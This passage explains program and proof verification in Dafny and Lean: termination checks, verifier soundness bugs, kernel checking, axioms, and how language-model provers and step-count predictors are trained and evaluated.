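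Sometimes the termination proof needs the postcondition. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, discuss McCarthy's 91 function, which returns n − 10 if n > 100 and otherwise calls itself on the result of calling itself on n + 11. It returns 91 for every n up to 100. The termination measure can be 100 − n. If n is 95, the inner call is on 106 and returns 96, and the outer call on 96 lowers the measure from 5 to 4. But Dafny can derive the inner result of 96 only from the postcondition, so it has to prove the postcondition and the decrease in the measure together.

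A programmer can also skip the termination check by writing "decreases *" on a loop or a compiled method. Any method that contains such a loop or calls such a method must also be marked "decreases *". With both the loop and the method marked this way, Dafny would accept the broken binary search, but it would prove only partial correctness, meaning that the method's answer is right whenever it returns.

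### Lemmas that call themselves

Dafny does not allow "decreases *" on functions or lemmas, because one without a decreasing measure could make the logic inconsistent. A method that runs forever only fails to give an answer.

A recursive function's definition can introduce a contradiction. If F(x) is defined as F(x) + 1, subtracting F(x) from both sides gives 0 = 1. *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny* (Leino, 2016) gives a rule that prevents this, which is that a recursive function is well defined if every recursive call decreases in some well-founded order.

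In a lemma, the postcondition is the theorem and the body is the proof. Calling a lemma makes its postcondition available to the caller, and Dafny uses only the lemma's specification at that point, not its body. This allows the following attempt:

```
lemma Bogus()
  ensures false
{
  Bogus();
}
```

After the recursive call, Dafny may assume the postcondition of Bogus, which is "false". The lemma has to prove that same postcondition, so the postcondition check passes. Any other method could then call Bogus to prove anything. Only the termination check prevents this. Because the lemma has no arguments, its measure does not decrease at the recursive call, so Dafny rejects it.

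Adding an argument n and calling Bogus(n + 1) also fails, because the measure rises. Calling Bogus(n − 1) whenever n > 0 lowers the measure, but when n is 0 the lemma makes no recursive call, and Dafny can't prove "false" without one.

A legitimate lemma uses the same kind of call. Let Sum(n) be the total of the numbers from 1 to n, and suppose a lemma states that 2·Sum(n) = n(n + 1). For n = 5, the lemma calls itself on 4, which gives 2·Sum(4) = 20. Adding 5 to the sum adds 10 to the doubled total, which makes 30, or 5 × 6. This is proof by induction. *Automatic Induction* explains that the recursive call is the induction hypothesis and that the termination check ensures the induction is well-founded.

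### What the solver proves with no hints

A Dafny lemma does not have to be about a program. To compare Dafny with Lean, Bakšys and colleagues wrote 244 mathematics test problems as Dafny lemmas with empty bodies. Dafny proved 95 of them, and 106 of another 244 kept for validation. Dafny and Lean's automatic tactic, "grind", both solved 67 of the test problems. Dafny alone solved another 28, and grind alone solved another 12.

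They then asked eight general-purpose models to write the missing hints. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the share of test problems proved from 38.9% to 62.7% in up to four attempts per problem.

These proofs rest on mathematical facts that Dafny assumes without checking, and at least some of these assumptions are faulty as printed in the paper. The function log accepts any real number x, and its assumed properties make the result positive exactly when x > 1, negative exactly when 0 < x < 1, and zero exactly when x = 1. So log(0) would have to be a real number that is not positive, negative or zero, which is impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof could in principle establish any lemma by mentioning log(0). The paper's logarithm with a chosen base has a similar problem when the base is below 1.

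The released files may contain preconditions that the printed version lacks. Most of the results with empty proofs do not depend on these definitions. When Bakšys and colleagues removed the file of definitions, 142 of the 201 problems that Dafny had proved on its own still passed. They later proved 128 of the 160 lemmas that a second file had assumed, using a model to write 70 of the proofs. If the flaw is real, it lies in the assumptions, which are part of the trusted base, and Dafny's conclusions still follow from them.

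### A model that writes the program and the proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a system in which a model writes whole Dafny files, with code, invariants, assertions and termination arguments, and repairs them from the verifier's errors. A proposer model receives the specification and returns a complete file. The file then goes through four checks:

1. A script confirms that every original "requires" and "ensures" clause is still there.
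2. A text filter rejects constructs that bypass the proof, such as "assume", which adds a fact without checking it.
3. Dafny verifies the file and returns any errors with their locations, in some cases with a counterexample.
4. A second model looks for tricks that the scripts would miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

If any check fails, the proposer tries again. It receives its last attempt in full, the feedback on that attempt, and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. For the broken binary search, the feedback would point to the measure and might include the state lo = 3, hi = 4.

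At least as the paper describes it, the clause check would pass a file that keeps all the original clauses but adds "requires false" to the main method. No input satisfies that precondition, so Dafny would accept any method body. The reviewing model might flag the added clause, and the benchmark's scoring rules forbid changes to the given specification.

Breen and colleagues built the benchmark LCB-Pro-Dafny from 250 programming-competition problems, each with a formal specification. Using a reviewing model, they found and corrected 14 specifications that did not match the original problems. One had described a set of chosen objects as a list without ruling out duplicates.

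| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny, up to 20 attempts | AxDafny solutions that also passed the competition's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | not reported |
| Total | 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 141 (56.4%) | |

The gain is large, but it comes from comparing twenty attempts with feedback to one without. Twenty independent attempts by GPT-5.5 would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the feedback. The results also depend on the model. AxDafny verified 86 of the easy problems with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, 75 at low reasoning, and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5.

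AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) on DafnyBench, an older benchmark in which a model only restores missing invariants and assertions. A single attempt by the same model verified 68.5%. Most of the improvement came in the first five attempts, whereas on LCB-Pro-Dafny the success rate kept rising after that. The previous best result, about 86%, came from *DafnyPro* (2026), which used a library of proof strategies and a much older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of AxDafny's lead may come from its newer model.

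Breen and colleagues translated the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the competition's own tests. Only 38 passed. Of the rest, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer.

One reason is that the specifications do not limit running time. A search that checks every element in turn would satisfy both postconditions of BinarySearch, but on a million elements it could take a million steps, while binary search needs about twenty. The measure does not distinguish the two searches either, because hi − lo starts at a million and only has to decrease. Breen and colleagues also blame the Python translation, which handles structures such as sets slowly.

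A program that times out produces no output to compare, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the slow programs were correct. They also cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never ends. Dafny normally rejects programs that might not end, but "decreases *" turns off that check, and Breen and colleagues do not list it among their forbidden constructs. Banning it would rule out endless programs, and counting the solutions that use it would show how many might be endless.

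### Correct programs that Dafny rejects

When Dafny rejects a correct program because an invariant is missing, a model can usually add one after reading the error message. Timeouts are harder to fix because the solver may fail even when the proof contains every fact it needs.

Statements that begin with "forall" are a common cause of timeouts. The precondition of BinarySearch states a separate fact about every pair of positions. Z3 cannot try them all, so it chooses pairs by matching patterns in the formula. To show that key does not occur at some position k before mid, it needs the pair (k, mid). In a large proof, each fact it tries can bring in new expressions that match other "forall" statements, and the search can grow out of control. An edit that seems harmless, such as adding a true assertion, can change which facts Z3 tries and make a working proof time out.

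In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used measurements of the solver's work to guide repairs. They verified 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs, in about 74,500 lines of Dafny. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, wrote the programs and proofs, while a person reviewed the specifications and sometimes suggested changing strategy.

Their largest reported reduction in solver work was on the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a graph that every path to a given point must pass through. Its main method had 36 timeouts and used 2,098 million of Z3's resource units, which measure the solver's work. Claude hid the definitions of the method's conditions from the solver and moved the reasoning that needed them into separate lemmas. The timeouts disappeared and resource use fell to 144 million units. Hiding only some of the definitions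 had often failed.

Dafny normally sends several assertions to the solver together, but a programmer can ask it to check each one separately. This cut the solver's work on one method from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. But separate checks can repeat work that the assertions would have shared, and on another algorithm the solver ran out of memory until Claude hid part of the context. Wesselink and colleagues therefore take measurements for each method to choose its setting. They also require the finished file to pass under Dafny's ordinary settings, since a condition that passes alone can fail when checked with others.

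In seven cases that resisted all these techniques, the proof failed because the statement was false. To catch such mistakes early, the team runs a Python version of the program on random inputs and tests each proposed invariant. It also alters states from real runs to see whether an invariant is too weak. For instance, without the condition hi ≤ a.Length, real runs of BinarySearch would still behave properly. But Dafny would also have to check a four-element array with lo = 3 and hi = 100, where reading position 51 would fail.

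The measurements seem to have helped with proofs that had been stuck for weeks, although no comparison group worked without them. The team finished every algorithm except one, a method for splitting a graph into its triconnected components, whose proof had reached 16,658 lines.

### Faulty programs that Dafny accepts

Dafny could wrongly accept a program because of an error in its translation to Boogie, in the formulas Boogie generates or in Z3. The standard workflow has no small kernel that rechecks a finished proof, so such an error can go undetected.

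In *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors by generating about 100,000 random programs a day for three months. Each program had no input and only one possible run, so running it showed whether its assertions were true. If Dafny accepted a false assertion or rejected a true one, the team had found a possible bug.

They found 31 bugs, and Dafny's developers confirmed all of them. Three were soundness bugs in the verifier. In one, Dafny accepted a program that created an array without giving its length, which the language forbids. Another involved sets of functions, which Dafny should not allow because it cannot test whether two functions are equal. Eight more bugs made the verifier reject correct programs. For example, the verifier could not prove that the list [1] is not the beginning of the list [2].

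Another 19 bugs were in the compilers, which turn verified Dafny into languages such as C# and Java. All the compilers translated "contains the set" as "is contained in the set", so a program could pass verification and then compute the wrong answer. By publication, the developers had fixed seven compiler bugs and one bug in the code that prints programs, but none of the 11 in the verifier.

The team found two of the three soundness bugs while testing the compilers and the third while describing Dafny's rules for the test generator. The tests designed to find soundness bugs found none of them. The random programs contained no loops or recursion, so they did not test loop invariants or the "decreases" check. Irfan and colleagues note that Fonseca and colleagues (2017) had earlier found several other soundness bugs in Dafny while testing verified distributed systems, and that other researchers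 have used random testing to find bugs in SMT solvers.

The developers have continued to fix problems of this kind. Version 4.6.0, from March 2024, added a missing check on conditions that compare two states of memory. Softpedia's *Dafny Changelog* (2024) lists the omission as a "soundness issue".

Testing can find such bugs but cannot show that none remain. Nezamabadi and colleagues rebuilt part of Dafny inside HOL4, a proof assistant with a small kernel. They proved that a program meets its specification if its verification conditions hold, and that their compiler preserves this guarantee. CakeML, a second compiler that already had a correctness proof, extends the guarantee to machine code. Their version of Dafny covers loops, arrays and methods that call each other, including the 91 function, but not yet objects. For their examples, they also proved the verification conditions in HOL4,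 so the result does not depend on Z3.

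## A Lean proof checked step by step

Lean has a small kernel like HOL4's. A few-line proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n shows what reaches the kernel and what happens there.

It looks too obvious to need a proof. But Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number: a + 0 is a, and a + (k + 1) is (a + k) + 1. So n + 0 = n holds by definition, while 0 + n stays as it is until Lean knows whether n is 0 or one more than some k. The proof therefore goes by induction:

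```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

A goal is a statement that remains to be proved, together with the facts available for proving it. Here are the goals after each tactic:

| Tactic | Goals left | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 + n = n |
| induction n | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0; and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, given ih: 0 + k = k |
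| rfl | 1 | 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, given ih |
| exact congrArg Nat.succ ih | 0 | none |

The tactic "rfl" proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. The last line takes the induction hypothesis, ih, and adds 1 to both sides. The number of goals went up before it came down, even though the proof has no wasted steps, so it is not a rank.

### What the kernel receives

The kernel sees none of these tactics. It receives the proof term they produced, which in slightly simplified form is:

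```
Nat.rec (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m)
  rfl
  (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
  n
```

Nat.rec is the recursor for natural numbers. Given a result for 0 and a function that turns a result for k into one for k + 1, it gives a result for any n. The "motive" gives the type of the result for each number m. When n is 3, the term starts from a proof of 0 + 0 = 0 and applies the function three times, which gives proofs of 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3.

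In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are the values of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same job as checking that a program returns a number where it promised a number. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the procedure. For this theorem it comes to four steps:

1. The kernel confirms that the name zero_plus is free and that the statement is a proper type with no stray variables.
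2. It works out the type of the proof term.
3. It compares that type with the statement.
4. If they match, it adds the theorem to the environment, the record of everything accepted so far, and later proofs can use it.

In the second and third steps, the kernel has to compare expressions by computation. For the case of k + 1, the recursor requires a proof of 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and the term supplies a proof of (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. The definition of addition turns the first statement into the second, so the kernel treats them as the same. Such expressions are called definitionally equal. If the term had used `rfl` in this case too, the kernel would have had to match 0 + k with k, which it can't do by computation because k is unknown.

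### The elaborator gives the messages

The elaborator, which is much larger than the kernel, translates source text into the kernel's language. It runs the tactics, fills in details that the author left out, and records the goals and error messages. When a model in a repair loop receives an error about a failed tactic, the error normally comes from the elaborator, and the kernel has not received a finished proof.

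A bug in the elaborator can cause a confusing message or a wrong rejection. But according to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the Lean Language Reference, the kernel must check each new definition before it enters the environment. A false theorem could therefore get in only through a bug in the kernel or through code that bypasses it. A separate tool, lean4checker, guards against such code by rechecking stored proofs with the kernel.

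The elaborator also translates the theorem's statement. If unusual notation turns 0 + n = n into a different statement, the kernel will correctly check a proof of that other statement.

### Missing proofs and axioms

Suppose a model proves the first case and writes "sorry" for the second. The elaborator fills the gap with an axiom named sorryAx, so Lean gives only a warning. An axiom is a declaration with a type but no value, so the kernel has no proof to check and confirms only that the type is well formed. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows the danger by declaring "False" as an axiom and using it to prove that 2 = 5.

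The placeholder lets Lean check that the steps of a proof fit together before any of them has been proved. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a proof sketch in ordinary language, turns each step into a Lean statement that ends in "sorry", and then replaces the placeholders one by one.

To find out what a finished theorem assumes, an author writes "#print axioms" and its name. For zero_plus, Lean should reply that it does not depend on any axioms, and for the version with the gap it would list sorryAx. Many ordinary theorems depend on some of Lean's three standard axioms:

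- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal;
- Quot.sound: related elements become equal when Lean groups them into classes;
- Classical.choice: from the fact that a type has a value, one can obtain such a value.

The list should contain nothing else, according to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who claim a proof. If an axiom has "_native" in its name, the proof relies on the result of compiled code, so trusting the proof also requires trusting Lean's compiler.

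Ax-Prover's final check is that the file compiles without errors and doesn't contain "sorry" or its equivalent, "admit". As described, this check would pass a theorem that uses an unfinished lemma from another file or depends on a new axiom the model declared. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on would reveal both problems.

### Recursion without a termination checker

Like Dafny, Lean must restrict recursion to rule out circular proofs, but its kernel has no termination checker. The elaborator has to rewrite every recursive function using recursors such as Nat.rec, and any function it can rewrite this way terminates.

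The rewriting is easiest for structural recursion, in which every recursive call is on a part of the argument. For example, a countdown function that matches its argument against k + 1 and calls itself on k is structural, because k is a part of k + 1. The rule depends on how the call's argument is written. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* shows that Lean still accepts the countdown if the call is on k + 0, but structural recursion fails if the call is on 0 + k. The two calls always do the same thing, but k + 0 reduces to k by computation, while 0 + k equals k only by the theorem above.

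Other functions need a measure. This one counts how many times n can be halved, rounding down, before it is at most 1:

```
def halvings (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0
  else halvings (n / 2) + 1
termination_by n
decreasing_by omega
```

Starting from 13, n takes the values 13, 6, 3 and 1, so the result is 3. The line "termination_by n" specifies the measure, and "decreasing_by" gives the tactics that prove it decreases. For each recursive call, Lean generates a goal to prove that the measure of the call's arguments is less than the measure of the function's own arguments. Here the goal is n/2 < n, and Lean adds the fact that n is not at most 1, because the call is in the "else" branch. The proof needs this fact because 0/2 is not less than 0. Without the test, the function would reach 0 and call itself on 0 forever.

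The author could have left out both lines. Lean tries each parameter as a measure, as well as differences such as j − i when i < j is known, and "omega" is among the tactics it uses by default. For a binary search like the one in Dafny, it finds the pair (j, j − i), where i and j mark the ends of the range. This pair is correct, but j − i alone would be enough.

The kernel still has no built-in notion of a measure, so the elaborator translates the definition once more. In Lean, a number is accessible if every smaller number is accessible. Zero is accessible because no number is smaller, so 1 is too, and so on. A proof that 6 is accessible contains a proof that 3 is, and the proof of n/2 < n locates it. The elaborator turns "halvings" into a function that recurses on these proofs, going from each proof to a part of it, so the recursion is again structural. The positive fractions ordered by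 size have no such proofs because that order is not well-founded.

The drawback is that the equation halvings 6 = halvings 3 + 1 typically no longer holds by computation, although Lean automatically proves it as a theorem. A model that has learned to finish such goals with "rfl" may apply the tactic to a true statement and get an error.

### When no measure is available

The Collatz sequence halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Here n cannot serve as the progress measure because it can increase, as when 7 goes to 22. Lean would require a proof that 3n + 1 < n, which is false for every n. Starting from 7, the sequence reaches 1 after 16 steps, climbing as high as 52.

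A cleverer measure might exist, because the number of steps left would work if the sequence always reaches 1. But proving that this number is always finite means proving the Collatz conjecture, and any measure that Lean accepted for every n would also prove it. Revising the code in response to error messages doesn't remove the need for that proof.

The keyword "partial" lets an author define the function anyway:

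```
partial def collatz (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0
  else if n % 2 = 0 then collatz (n / 2) + 1
  else collatz (3 * n + 1) + 1
```

The compiled program runs normally and returns 16 for 7, but the kernel receives only the function's name and type. Because the kernel has no access to the definition, no one can use it to prove that collatz 7 = 16. Lean also requires the result type to have at least one value. The natural numbers meet this condition, but a false statement has no proofs and so fails it, which is why "partial" does not allow circular proofs.

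A Dafny method marked "decreases *" loses fewer guarantees, because its postconditions still hold whenever it returns. Lean has something comparable for functions with certain result types, including Option, whose values are either a result or nothing. If such a function uses "partial_fixpoint" instead of a measure, it keeps its defining equation, and Lean generates a theorem for reasoning about the results it returns.

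### Rewarding single tactics

The elaborator's messages show which tactics failed and where, which is more information than the final verdict provides. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used this information to train models.

The usual method gives a proof a score of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The model writes several attempts at the same theorem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. An attempt that fails on its last line scores the same as one that fails on its first. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that theorem.

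Kim and Yun keep this reward and add a score for each tactic T in a proof Y:

- φ(Y, T) = 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof;
- φ(Y, T) = −0.05 if the proof fails and T comes before the first error;
- φ(Y, T) = −0.1 if the proof fails and T is at or after the first error.

A failed attempt at zero_plus might use "rfl" for both cases. The "induction" line and the first "rfl" would get −0.05 each, and the second "rfl" would get −0.1. Training then subtracts the share of attempts that passed. If one attempt in four passed, the three tactics end up at −0.30, −0.30 and −0.35, while every tactic in the successful proof gets 0.75. A valid tactic in a failed proof is therefore still penalized, but slightly less than the tactic that failed.

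The first-error rule is stricter than Lean. If the case for 0 fails, Lean can still check the case for k + 1 and find it correct, but the rule still gives that case −0.1. Kim and Yun argue that a model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on it. When they removed the rule, results fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, both of which write Lean without reasoning in ordinary language. Training used 10,000 samples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. Each theorem got four attempts, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each attempt. An attempt that ran out of time scored 0, both as a whole and for each tactic. Taken literally, that is higher than the −0.05 given to a valid tactic in an attempt that failed within the time limit.

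The score for a tactic goes to its first token, the fragment of text where the model selects a tactic such as "induction" or "rfl". Spreading the score over the whole tactic gave lower results on both benchmarks.

### How much the tactic scores added

The table gives the percentage of problems that STP-Lean solved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics problems.

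| Further training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Both rewards, −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Both rewards, −0.05 and −0.1 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof reward gained 1.3 points on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, or about three of its 244 test problems. On ProofNet it gained 1.2 points with 32 attempts and nothing with 64. For the DeepSeek model, the gains over whole-proof reward were between 0.4 and 1.0 points. Kim and Yun report standard deviations of up to 1 point, so several of these differences could be noise.

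Tactic scores did not work as a replacement for the whole-proof reward. Used alone on STP-Lean, they gave 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet with 64 attempts.

The version in the third row of the table gives every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so the score no longer depends on which tactic failed. It depends only on whether the whole proof passed, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Yet this version had the best MiniF2F result with 32 attempts and came within half a point of the best with 64. Most of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on those tokens rather than from Lean's feedback on individual tactics. On ProofNet, distinguishing valid from failed tactics does seem to help, by about one point.

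### A valid step can lead nowhere

To prove that some natural number m satisfies m × m = 9, a model can propose the value 2 with the tactic "refine ⟨2, ?_⟩". Lean accepts this step, even though it replaces a provable goal with a false one, 2 × 2 = 9.

Lean is correct to accept 2. A tactic is valid if proofs of the new goals would give a proof of the old one, and a proof of 2 × 2 = 9 would show that a suitable m exists. The new goals need not be provable, even if the old one was. In a failed attempt, proposing 2 gets −0.05, the same as proposing 3 would get if the model made an error later.

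Lean's own automation can run into this problem. The Lean Language Reference gives a variant of the Ackermann function that uses the pair of its arguments as the measure. One recursive call goes from (m + 1, n + 1) to (m/2 + 1, n). The pair always falls in dictionary order on this call, because the first component never rises and the second always falls. But the default tactic applies a rule that requires the first component to fall, which leaves the goal m/2 + 1 < m + 1. When m is 0, this goal becomes 1 < 1, which is false. The rule is valid and the function does terminate, but the tactic does not go back to try another rule, so Lean rejects the definition. The programmer has to supply a proof using a rule that allows the first component to stay the same.

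A valid step can also contribute nothing to a proof. Kim and Yun describe their trained model's failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, about functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model wrote out the equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called "omega". That tactic handles linear arithmetic on integers but not statements about an unknown function, so it failed. The "omega" call got the larger penalty, and all the valid steps before it got the smaller one. In a successful proof, a pointless line, such as a proof that 1 = 1, scores 1 like every other line. The average length of the model's proofs stayed stable during training, so it does not seem to have exploited this by padding them.

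Kim and Yun motivate their scores with an idealised value V, the probability that the model will complete a partial proof. They argue that V rises with every step that causes no error. They write the new value as V/q, where q is the probability that the next tactic is valid, so the new value cannot be less than V.

That holds on average over the valid tactics, but not for each of them. Suppose that, for the goal about m × m = 9, the model writes an invalid tactic half the time, proposes 3 a quarter of the time and proposes 2 a quarter of the time, and that it always finishes the proof after proposing 3. At the start V is 1/4 and q is 1/2, so V/q is 1/2. This is the average of the real values after the two valid tactics, 1 for proposing 3 and 0 for proposing 2. Lean's messages do not distinguish these two steps. Kim and Yun present the argument as a way to interpret their scores and do not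 claim that it guarantees better training.

A search program therefore needs another way to judge whether accepted steps are bringing a proof closer to completion, such as a learned estimate of the steps left. Tan added a separate progress evaluator to the Lean system described earlier, to stop unproductive lines of reasoning. Early results were still weak on Dalek-Bench, a set of tasks from the verification of a real cryptography library. Tan concluded that the system needed better progress evaluation and rules for using its tools.

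## Predicting how many proof steps remain

A program that searches for a Lean proof keeps a tree of states, each consisting of the goals left after some sequence of tactics. In each round it picks one state, uses a model to generate possible next tactics, and runs them in Lean to get new states. Most states don't lead to a proof, so a lot depends on which one the program picks.

Best-first search, a common method, scores each proof state by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tactics leading to it, then picks the state with the highest score. Each logarithm is negative, so the score falls with every tactic, and a ten-tactic proof that is nearly finished can score below one that has barely begun. George and colleagues built LeanProgress to add an estimate of how much of the proof is left.

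### Labels from proofs that a search found

Training a predictor requires proof states labelled with the number of steps remaining. One training set came from running best-first search on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and Lean Workbook Plus, a collection of automatically formalized problems. If the search found several proofs of a theorem, only the shortest was kept, and each state in it was labelled with the number of steps from there to the end of the proof.

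A label can exceed the true distance if the search missed a shorter proof. The induction proof of 0 + n = n has three tactics, but "omega" proves the theorem in one. If the search found only the induction proof, the starting state would get the label 3 instead of 1.

The proofs averaged only 2.47 steps, so a model could have scored well by always guessing one or two. George and colleagues therefore kept 1% of the data from proofs of one to five steps, 30% from six to ten, 50% from 11 to 15, 70% from 16 to 20, and all of the data from longer proofs. This raised the average to 10.1 steps. In the test set, 3,700 of the 8,820 states come from proofs of more than 20 steps, so the overall accuracy is measured on generally longer proofs than the search usually found.

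The predictor is a version of DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Given the current goals and the tactics used so far, it predicted the exact label for 75.8% of test states, with an average error of 3.15 steps. Without the earlier tactics, accuracy fell to 62.5% and the average error rose to 5.08 steps.

### Do the accuracy and the error fit together?

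An exact prediction has an error of zero, so the whole average error comes from the misses. Dividing the average error by the share of misses gives the size of a typical miss, which is the last column here:

| Steps in the proof | Exact predictions | Average error | Average error of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78.5% | 1.12 | 5.2 |
| 6–10 | 62.1% | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| 11–15 | 69.8% | 4.15 | 13.7 |
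| 16–20 | 75.4% | 2.85 | 11.6 |
| 21 or more | 78.2% | 5.05 | 23.2 |

The figures are consistent with each other but imply an odd pattern. On the longest proofs, the model was exactly right for 78.2% of states and wrong by about 23 steps on the rest. A model that can roughly estimate the remaining steps should often miss by one or two. On the shortest proofs, no label exceeds 5, so an average miss of 5.2 means some predictions were well above any possible label.

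George and colleagues suggest that earlier tactics can reveal a repeated technique, which might make the remaining steps in some long proofs easy to count. That could explain the exact predictions but not the size of the misses. Weighting the rows by their numbers of states gives totals of 75.4% and 3.32 steps, which differ slightly from the reported 75.8% and 3.15. The individual predictions would show whether the misses are this large.

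### Ranking two states

The search combines the predicted steps with the tactic probabilities:

C = αN + (1 − α)P, where N = −2n̂/N_max.

Here P is the total log probability, n̂ is the predicted number of steps left, and N_max is the largest number of steps for any state in the proof. N therefore normally lies between −2 and 0. The weight α sets how much the prediction counts, and the search continues from the state with the highest C.

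Suppose that N_max is 10 and the search has two candidates:

| State | Predicted steps | N | P | C at α = 0 | C at α = 0.2 | C at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.12 | −1.60 |
| B | 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.20 | −1.04 | −0.40 |

Using probabilities alone, the search picks A. At α = 0.2 it picks B, because B looks much closer to the end and its tactics are only slightly less probable. If B's log probability were −2.0, its score at α = 0.2 would drop to −1.68 and the search would pick A again. At α = 1 the search would still pick B, however improbable its tactics were.

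On theorems from Mathlib, with two minutes for each, the search solved these shares:

| Weight α | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (probabilities alone) | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 (predicted steps alone) | 18.5% |

The gain of 3.8 points is well above the variation between runs (about 0.7). For comparison, increasing the number of sampled tactics from 32 to 128 added another 2.0 points. A predictor based on a different model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, gave the exact number of remaining steps more often (79.4%) and raised the share solved to 46.4%.

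### Why the estimate fails alone

George and colleagues found that the predictor was exactly right three times out of four on states from finished proofs. This does not show that it can run a search by itself, because most states in a search are not on any finished proof. The training data contained no dead ends, so the model had no examples from which to learn to predict a high number of remaining steps for them.

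The search makes these errors matter more because it compares many states and explores the one with the lowest estimate. It explores a dead end with a mistaken estimate of 1 before a good state with a correct estimate of 3. The dead end's successors may also have low estimates, so the search can easily spend two minutes on them. Tactic probabilities help by steering the search away from steps that rarely occur in real proofs.

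Adding the estimate to the probabilities helped, so the estimate is useful for choosing among states that are already plausible, despite the fall to 18.5%. Measuring the predictor on dead ends as well would show how much of the fall they cause.

### A falling estimate proves nothing

The true number of steps left would behave much like a rank, because it falls by one at each step of a shortest proof. But no program can always give this number or correctly report that no proof exists, because no program can decide for every statement whether it has a Lean proof. LeanProgress only estimates the number, and its estimate can rise even after a good step. For example, after "induction" on 0 + n = n, the estimate could go from 2 to 3 because the two new goals might look like more work than the original one.

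A fractional estimate can also fall forever without the search finding a proof, like the value in the halving loop described earlier. A whole-number estimate must eventually stop falling, but it can go from 5 to 3, jump back to 5 and repeat. This can happen when a search rewrites a + b as b + a and then back again, since Lean accepts each step.

A simple check catches such loops without any learned estimate. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover that rejects a tactic if it leads back to a goal already on the path. In one typical run, this check removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted.

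A goal with no proof can also get a low estimate. The false goal 2 × 2 = 9 looks like arithmetic that a single tactic can prove, so an estimate of 1 would be unsurprising. A screenshot in the LeanProgress paper appears to show a similar case. Lean had failed to interpret a theorem about real numbers, so the goal's conclusion was only an error placeholder, and the predictor reported one step remaining.

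### Counting goals or errors

Lean reports the number of open goals after every tactic, so a search could use that count instead of a trained model. But the count doesn't measure how hard each goal is. In the proof of 0 + n = n, induction raised the count from one to two, so a search that minimised it would avoid such useful steps. The search also wouldn't penalise the tactic "exfalso", which replaces any goal with "False". The count stays at one, but the new goal is provable only if the available facts contradict each other.

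The number of errors in a complete attempt also doesn't reliably predict how many steps remain. Five misspelled lemma names may take a minute to fix, while one failed "omega" may mean that the main idea is wrong. A syntax error can stop Lean from checking the rest of a proof, so fixing it may raise the count. Replacing the difficult part with "sorry" removes its errors without proving it. An attempt with no errors in its tactics can still leave goals open.

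The prover in *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) samples five complete proofs of each theorem and starts a search only if all five fail. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all five failed on 69 of 244 competition problems. For 41 of those 69, Lean had accepted every step of an attempt but reported that goals remained. For ten of the 69, automatic tactics completed the proof from a rejected attempt, without another call to the model. An attempt with a failed step can therefore be closer to a proof than one in which every step succeeded.

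### AlphaProof's value function

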